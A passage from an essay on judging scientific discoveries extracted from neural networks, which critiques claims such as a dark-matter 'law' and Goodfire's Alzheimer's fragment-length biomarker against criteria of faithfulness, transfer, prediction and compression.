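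Faithfulness also helps researchers choose what to test. An account that is faithful to an accurate network has in effect already been checked against a lot of data, so it should be more likely to be right than a guess. Weilert and colleagues' results suggest that the benefit can be large. Among the motifs their network-based method had not selected, almost none of the 5,000 that best matched the proteins' preferred sequence showed specific binding. The selected motifs usually did, even when they matched that sequence less well.

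An extraction method can have a good record of confirmed claims without being faithful to the network, but the record may then mislead us about where the claims come from. Suppose a team extracts ten disease genes from a network, but a software error replaces them with the ten most-studied genes. Several may well pass an experiment, because researchers have often studied a gene heavily because they already had reason to think it matters. The confirmed claims would be true, but they wouldn't have come from the network. If the team then applied the method to a disease that nobody has studied, its record would give no reason to trust the new list.

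Checking the account against the network would have exposed the error before any experiment. When an experiment fails, the same check helps show whether the fault lies in the data, the network or the extraction. In Weilert and colleagues' edit of the weak motif, the network's prediction was slightly off, so a better extraction method wouldn't have corrected that prediction. If the network had predicted the result correctly and the extracted rule had not, the team would have needed a new rule rather than a new network.

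## How discovery claims run the criteria together

A study that extracts an account from a network usually produces several results, such as a faithfulness score, a prediction score and a comparison with known facts. An abstract or a news story then has to state the discovery in a sentence or two, and it's easy to let one result stand in for another. Five substitutions can happen:

1. A test shows that an account matches the network, and a report calls the account true of the domain.
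2. The network predicts accurately, and the account gets the credit.
3. A method recovers facts that people already know, and researchers offer this as evidence for a claim that nobody has checked.
4. A formula fits simulated data, and its discoverers call it a law of nature.
5. A prediction comes true, and people take this to confirm the explanation that came with it.

### A law from a simulated universe

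In the abstract of their dark matter paper, Cranmer and colleagues accurately describe their result as "a new analytic formula". In the conclusion, they say they have "discovered a new law for cosmological dark matter". But the data came from a simulation whose programmers had already put in the law of gravity. The formula summarizes what gravity did to one set of starting conditions. If real dark matter behaves differently from the simulated kind, the formula could be wrong about real halos even if it is right about every simulated one.

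Cranmer and colleagues also extracted a second formula that might help with a test on real data. It uses the halos' speeds instead of their masses, because velocities are the most direct information astronomers have about halos. This formula was only about as accurate as the one the researchers had designed by hand.

The same paper first recovers known force laws and energies from simulated particles. It then turns to whether the strategy will also work for "unknown laws", with the halo formula as an example. The recoveries show that the method can work, but the paper's own figures show that success on one law is a poor guide to success on another. Gravity and the force between electric charges have the same form, a product of two masses or two charges divided by r². Yet with the training penalty that the team also used for the halos, the true force accounted for about 98 per cent or more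 of the variation in the network's messages for gravity and less than 1 per cent for charges.

### Testing a method on known traits

Researchers who want to know whether a method can make discoveries have little choice but to test it on things they already know, because they have no answers to check it against elsewhere. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* does this with photographs of animals. The team trained sparse autoencoders on the activity of an image network, without labels for body parts or markings, and checked whether the features matched what biologists had already described.

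The fish data included outlines of ten body parts, such as the head and the dorsal fin. For seven of these parts, the best feature reached an average precision of at least 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The butterfly test was closer to a real research question. Some subspecies of *Heliconius erato* and *Heliconius melpomene* look almost identical because they have evolved to mimic each other. For three such pairs, the team ranked the features by how well they separated the two species, and a co-author who knows these butterflies examined the top five for each pair. In every pair, three to five of these were known distinguishing traits, including the highest-ranked one.

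This is a good result for a search tool, but it is weak evidence about the features that matched nothing. Suppose a method returns 100 features, of which 80 match known traits and ten are errors. The errors must all be among the 20 unmatched features, so only half of the possible discoveries are real, even though 90 per cent of all the features are. The test also counts a real new trait as a failure, because it isn't on the list of known traits.

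Known traits are probably also easier to find than unknown ones. The autoencoders recovered common fish parts more reliably than rare ones, and a trait biologists have missed for a century is likely to be rare or subtle. The paper says that it tests an instrument and leaves the discovery of unknown phenomena to future work.

Its one small surprise was that the *melpomene* photograph ranked highest on one feature, the shape of the hindwing rays, was a mislabeled *erato*.

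### An Alzheimer's signal in the blood

A claim about Alzheimer's disease from January 2026 is worth examining in full, because its authors published enough detail to separate the steps.

Dying cells release DNA into the blood, where enzymes cut it into short pieces called cell-free DNA. The DNA is wound around protein spools called nucleosomes, which protect it from the enzymes. According to *Cell-free DNA size deconvolution resolves nucleosomal origins and reveals tumor-associated fragmentomic alterations*, about 147 bases wrap around the spool and a linking protein stabilizes about 20 more. The most common fragment in blood plasma is therefore about 167 bases long. Fragment lengths partly reflect how the cells had packed their DNA and how they died.

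Prima Mente, a company that applies AI to brain disease, trained a network called Pleiades on human DNA and its *methylation*, chemical tags that help control which genes are active. The largest version has 7 billion parameters. The company then trained a second network that combines Pleiades' outputs for a person's DNA fragments to predict whether that person has Alzheimer's. For this, the company used blood from 81 people in an Oxford University study, about half of whom had a diagnosis. The patients and healthy people were well matched for age and sex.

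Goodfire, a company that analyses neural networks, worked with Prima Mente to find out what the predictions depended on. *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* (Goodfire, 2026) reports that the main signal appeared to be fragment length.

### From the network to fragment length

The team began with probes on Pleiades' last layer. The probes recovered a fragment's length and methylation accurately, but its position in the genome less well. As in the orbit experiments, a successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the information. Length is also about the easiest property for a network to pick up when it reads DNA one base at a time.

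The team therefore trained a sparse autoencoder on the same layer and used gradient attribution, which estimates how much a small change in each feature would affect the prediction. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length, although Goodfire had expected methylation to dominate.

The attribution is reasonable evidence that these nine features matter to the network, but it is less certain that they represent length. A longer fragment has room for more methylation sites, so a feature that counts sites would also correlate with length. Comparing fragments of equal length but with different numbers of sites would help settle this. Goodfire also reports no intervention on the lengths themselves, such as removing fragments from a healthy person's data until the lengths resemble a patient's and checking whether the diagnosis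 changes. Both tests could be done without new blood samples.

Goodfire also drew encouragement from the geometry of the network's activity. Fragments lie in order of length along a U-shaped curve, with special points near 147 and 167 bases. Goodfire suggests that the network devotes extra capacity to these lengths because they are biologically meaningful. (The results section describes a minimum of curvature at 167, while the discussion describes a peak.) But 167 is also the most common length in plasma, so a network trained to reproduce cell-free DNA would be expected to represent it precisely even if it had nothing to do with Alzheimer's.

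### Eleven numbers per person

The team then built a classifier without the network. They calculated seven statistics of fragment length, such as the median and the fraction of very short fragments, in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidate features. They drew 100 random resamples of the 81 people and kept the 11 features that their selection procedure chose in at least 90 of the resamples. They combined these features in a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability.

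To reduce the effect of differences between sample batches, the team replaced each statistic with its rank among the regions in the same person. Suppose three regions have average fragment lengths of 160, 165 and 170 bases in one person, and 150, 155 and 160 in another. The ranks are identical, so the classifier receives the same input for both people, even though the second person's fragments are shorter in all three regions. The account is therefore that *some regions have unusually short or long fragments compared with other regions in the same person*, which is different from saying that Alzheimer's patients have shorter DNA fragments.

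The classifier did well on the 81 people it was fitted to, but that is hardly evidence at all. Naming 11 features out of 2,478 takes

log₂(number of ways to choose 11 from 2,478) ≈ 99 bits

while simply listing 81 diagnoses takes at most 81 bits. By this count, the account is longer than the facts it has to explain. Its support has to come from people who played no part in building it.

Those people were 25 members of OPTIMA, a long-running Oxford study of memory and ageing. They differed from the first group mainly in age and method of diagnosis, and their samples may also have been collected or sequenced differently. Goodfire tested six classifiers on this group.

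| Features used | AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Cell type the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| Fragment length and methylation | 0.84 | 0.67–0.99 |
| Fragment length and cell type | 0.83 | 0.65–0.96 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

The interval for fragment length stays above 0.5, so the classifier probably does better than chance for people like these, but its performance could be anywhere from nearly useless to excellent.

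Goodfire concludes that fragment length generalizes better than the kinds of signal earlier studies used. The intervals overlap a good deal. That doesn't rule out a real difference, since every classifier scored the same 25 people, but Goodfire reports no direct test for one. The gain from adding the other features is even less certain. If the group contained 12 patients and 13 healthy people, there would be 156 possible pairs of one patient and one healthy person, and the rise from 0.78 to 0.84 would come from about nine of them.

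The newsletter Decoding Bio's *BioByte 146* gives the full network's AUROC as about 0.82, which would mean the short classifier performs almost as well. Even if both figures were measured on the same people, similar scores wouldn't show that the classifier and the network make similar diagnoses, because they could be wrong about different patients. Goodfire doesn't report how often they agree, so the classifier's output faithfulness is unknown.

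### Disease or handling?

This work does not test any biological mechanism. Goodfire acknowledges this in its limitations, where it says that fragment length could be predictive because it tracks the disease or because it correlates with something else, and that only experiments can establish a mechanism.

Blood handling is one possible "something else". White blood cells that burst in the tube release long pieces of DNA, so the lengths can depend on how long a sample waits before processing. The review *Nucleic acid liquid biopsies in Alzheimer's disease* raises a similar worry about the amount of cell-free DNA, which varies a lot between people, possibly because samples are collected and processed inconsistently.

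The ranking removes any effect that leaves the order of the regions unchanged, but not one that affects some regions more than others. The second cohort helps because a quirk of the first laboratory would probably not carry over. But if the patients' samples waited longer for processing than the healthy people's in both studies, the classifier could pass without detecting any disease. Splitting a few blood samples, which could come from people without Alzheimer's, and processing the halves at different times would show whether the delay changes the score.

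Another illness could also be responsible. *The Length and Distribution of Plasma Cell-Free DNA Fragments in Stroke Patients* (Cui, Du and colleagues, 2020) compared fragments from 48 people with a new stroke and 20 healthy people. Vascular disease is common among people with Alzheimer's, so a study of DNA fragments and Alzheimer's would need to measure vascular disease too.

Goodfire also applied its final classifier to people with Parkinson's disease and got an AUROC of 0.51, about the same as guessing. It takes this as a sign that the signal may be specific to Alzheimer's. The result could also be explained by an artefact in how the Alzheimer's samples were collected, since the Parkinson's samples would not contain it.

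In one place the post goes further than its limitations allow. Among the 11 features, the fraction of fragments shorter than a nucleosome core appeared more often than expected. Goodfire writes that this supports the hypothesis that truncated fragments "from dysregulated epigenetic states" are associated with the disease. The classifier's success supports an association between short fragments in certain regions and a diagnosis, but nobody measured where those fragments come from, which is part of the explanation. Similarly, some antibiotic candidates cured infected mice, but a cure doesn't show how a drug works.

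### What people knew about fragment length

The 2025 review *Recent Advances and Future Directions in Alzheimer's Disease Genetic Research* describes notable differences in fragmentation between Alzheimer's patients and healthy people, and cites a 2020 abstract by Santamaria and colleagues whose title states that finding. Goodfire therefore isn't quite right to say that the existing literature had linked Alzheimer's to methylation but not to fragment length.

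*Advancing Personalized Medicine in Alzheimer's Disease* (2025), by contrast, reports no significant difference in median length between 35 patients (167 bases) and 35 healthy people (165 bases). Goodfire's result is compatible with both findings, because the ranking discards overall differences in length.

Cancer researchers had also been using fragment lengths to detect tumors for years, so a specialist could have thought to try them on Alzheimer's without a neural network. Goodfire's narrower statement, that nobody had *systematically* applied fragment analysis to the disease, fits the record better. The new parts are a classifier based on relative fragment lengths across many regions and the test of that classifier on a second group of people.

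Goodfire presents the network's contribution as "hypothesis triage", meaning that the analysis picked one of many signals to try first. That's a sensible use, but one success can't show that it works better than asking a specialist. A fair comparison would have the analysis and a specialist each choose several signals for several diseases, then count how many of each one's choices hold up in new patients.

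### From a hypothesis to a major finding

Goodfire states the claim more strongly outside the research post. *Uncharted discoveries, unlocked from the models you built*, its page for potential customers, describes the work as the first major finding in the natural sciences to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model. The company also says there that the classifier was "validated on an independent cohort", without mentioning that the cohort had 25 people.

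The claim to be first also depends heavily on the term "foundation model", which usually means a large network trained for many uses. In 2021, Avsec and colleagues had already extracted a rule about protein binding from a smaller network, BPNet, and supported it by editing DNA in living cells. The Alzheimer's claim has had no comparable test.

The customer page also says that tracing a prediction through a network's features can "confirm whether predictions rely on real biological structure or dataset artifacts". This treats faithfulness as truth. The research post contradicts it, saying that interpretability shows which features drive a prediction, not whether they reflect biology or artefacts. The methods can help expose an artefact, as they did with the letters on the X-rays, but somebody has to recognise it. Anyone can see that a letter on an X-ray isn't part of a lung, but it is much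 harder to tell whether a short piece of DNA comes from a diseased brain or a warm test tube.

An article in the trade magazine GEN reports that Pleiades has an 89 per cent success rate in detecting early Alzheimer's and Parkinson's, and later says that Pleiades "demonstrated" that fragmentation patterns can act as a new class of biomarkers. The 89 per cent figure is for the network, and Goodfire's classifier couldn't detect Parkinson's at all. But a reader of the article could easily conclude that fragment patterns detect both diseases 89 per cent of the time.

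None of this coverage is an independent assessment. GEN quotes only Prima Mente, and Decoding Bio summarizes Goodfire's post without testing it. *Generating and decoding methylated DNA with a Human Epigenetic Foundation Model*, a 2026 conference paper about the network, makes no claim about Alzheimer's in its abstract. Goodfire said in January that validation in larger cohorts was under way. Testing a hundred people instead of 25 would roughly halve the uncertainty about the AUROC.

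### In defence of early claims

One reasonable defence of such claims is that the criteria often agree. An account that is true, general and short will tend to predict well, compress the data and transfer to new settings, so success on one criterion makes success on the others more likely.

However, some of this agreement comes from counting the same evidence twice. The Alzheimer's classifier was tested for both transfer and prediction on the same 25 people in the second cohort. A false clue can also satisfy several criteria at once. The patients' position on the X-ray table would do this if it were correlated with the disease in every hospital.

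Second, many authors claim only hypotheses. This is mostly true of Goodfire's research post, and it is true of the work on butterflies. It would be unfair to blame researchers for every claim that a marketing page or magazine makes about their results.

Finally, early work can't meet every test. Studying patients and running experiments is expensive, and a team that knows how to analyse a network may have no laboratory. According to Goodfire, Prima Mente needed to narrow down a huge number of possible signals before it could validate any of them experimentally. If teams had to finish every test before publishing, others would have fewer hypotheses to work on.

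This is a good argument for publishing early, but it doesn't justify the wording or leaving out easy tests. Writing "a formula for simulated halos" instead of "a new law" requires no further experiments. Goodfire could have changed the fragment lengths and rerun the network before anyone recruited another patient.

### The main cases compared

In the table, "passed" means that an account passed at least one test of that kind, however small. One experiment can count in several columns. The compression marks are rough estimates. For the two sets of force laws, the table also counts evidence about gravity that long predates neural networks.

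| Account | Faithfulness | Transfer | Prediction | Compression | Independent experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia | not tested | passed in some records, failed in others | passed under existing care | passed | not tested |
| Five force formulas from a transformer | failed | not tested | failed | not tested | failed |
| Newton's law from a graph network | failed over long periods | passed | passed | passed | passed |
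| Density formula for dark matter halos | failed on dense halos | passed within one simulation | passed within one simulation | passed | not tested |
| Gene regulation read from attention | not tested directly | failed | failed | not tested | failed |
| A Sox2 motif helps Nanog bind nearby | passed | passed at one site | passed at one site | not tested | passed at one site |
| Relative fragment lengths indicate Alzheimer's | passed on attribution, intervention not tested | passed in 25 people | passed in the same 25 people | failed so far | not tested |
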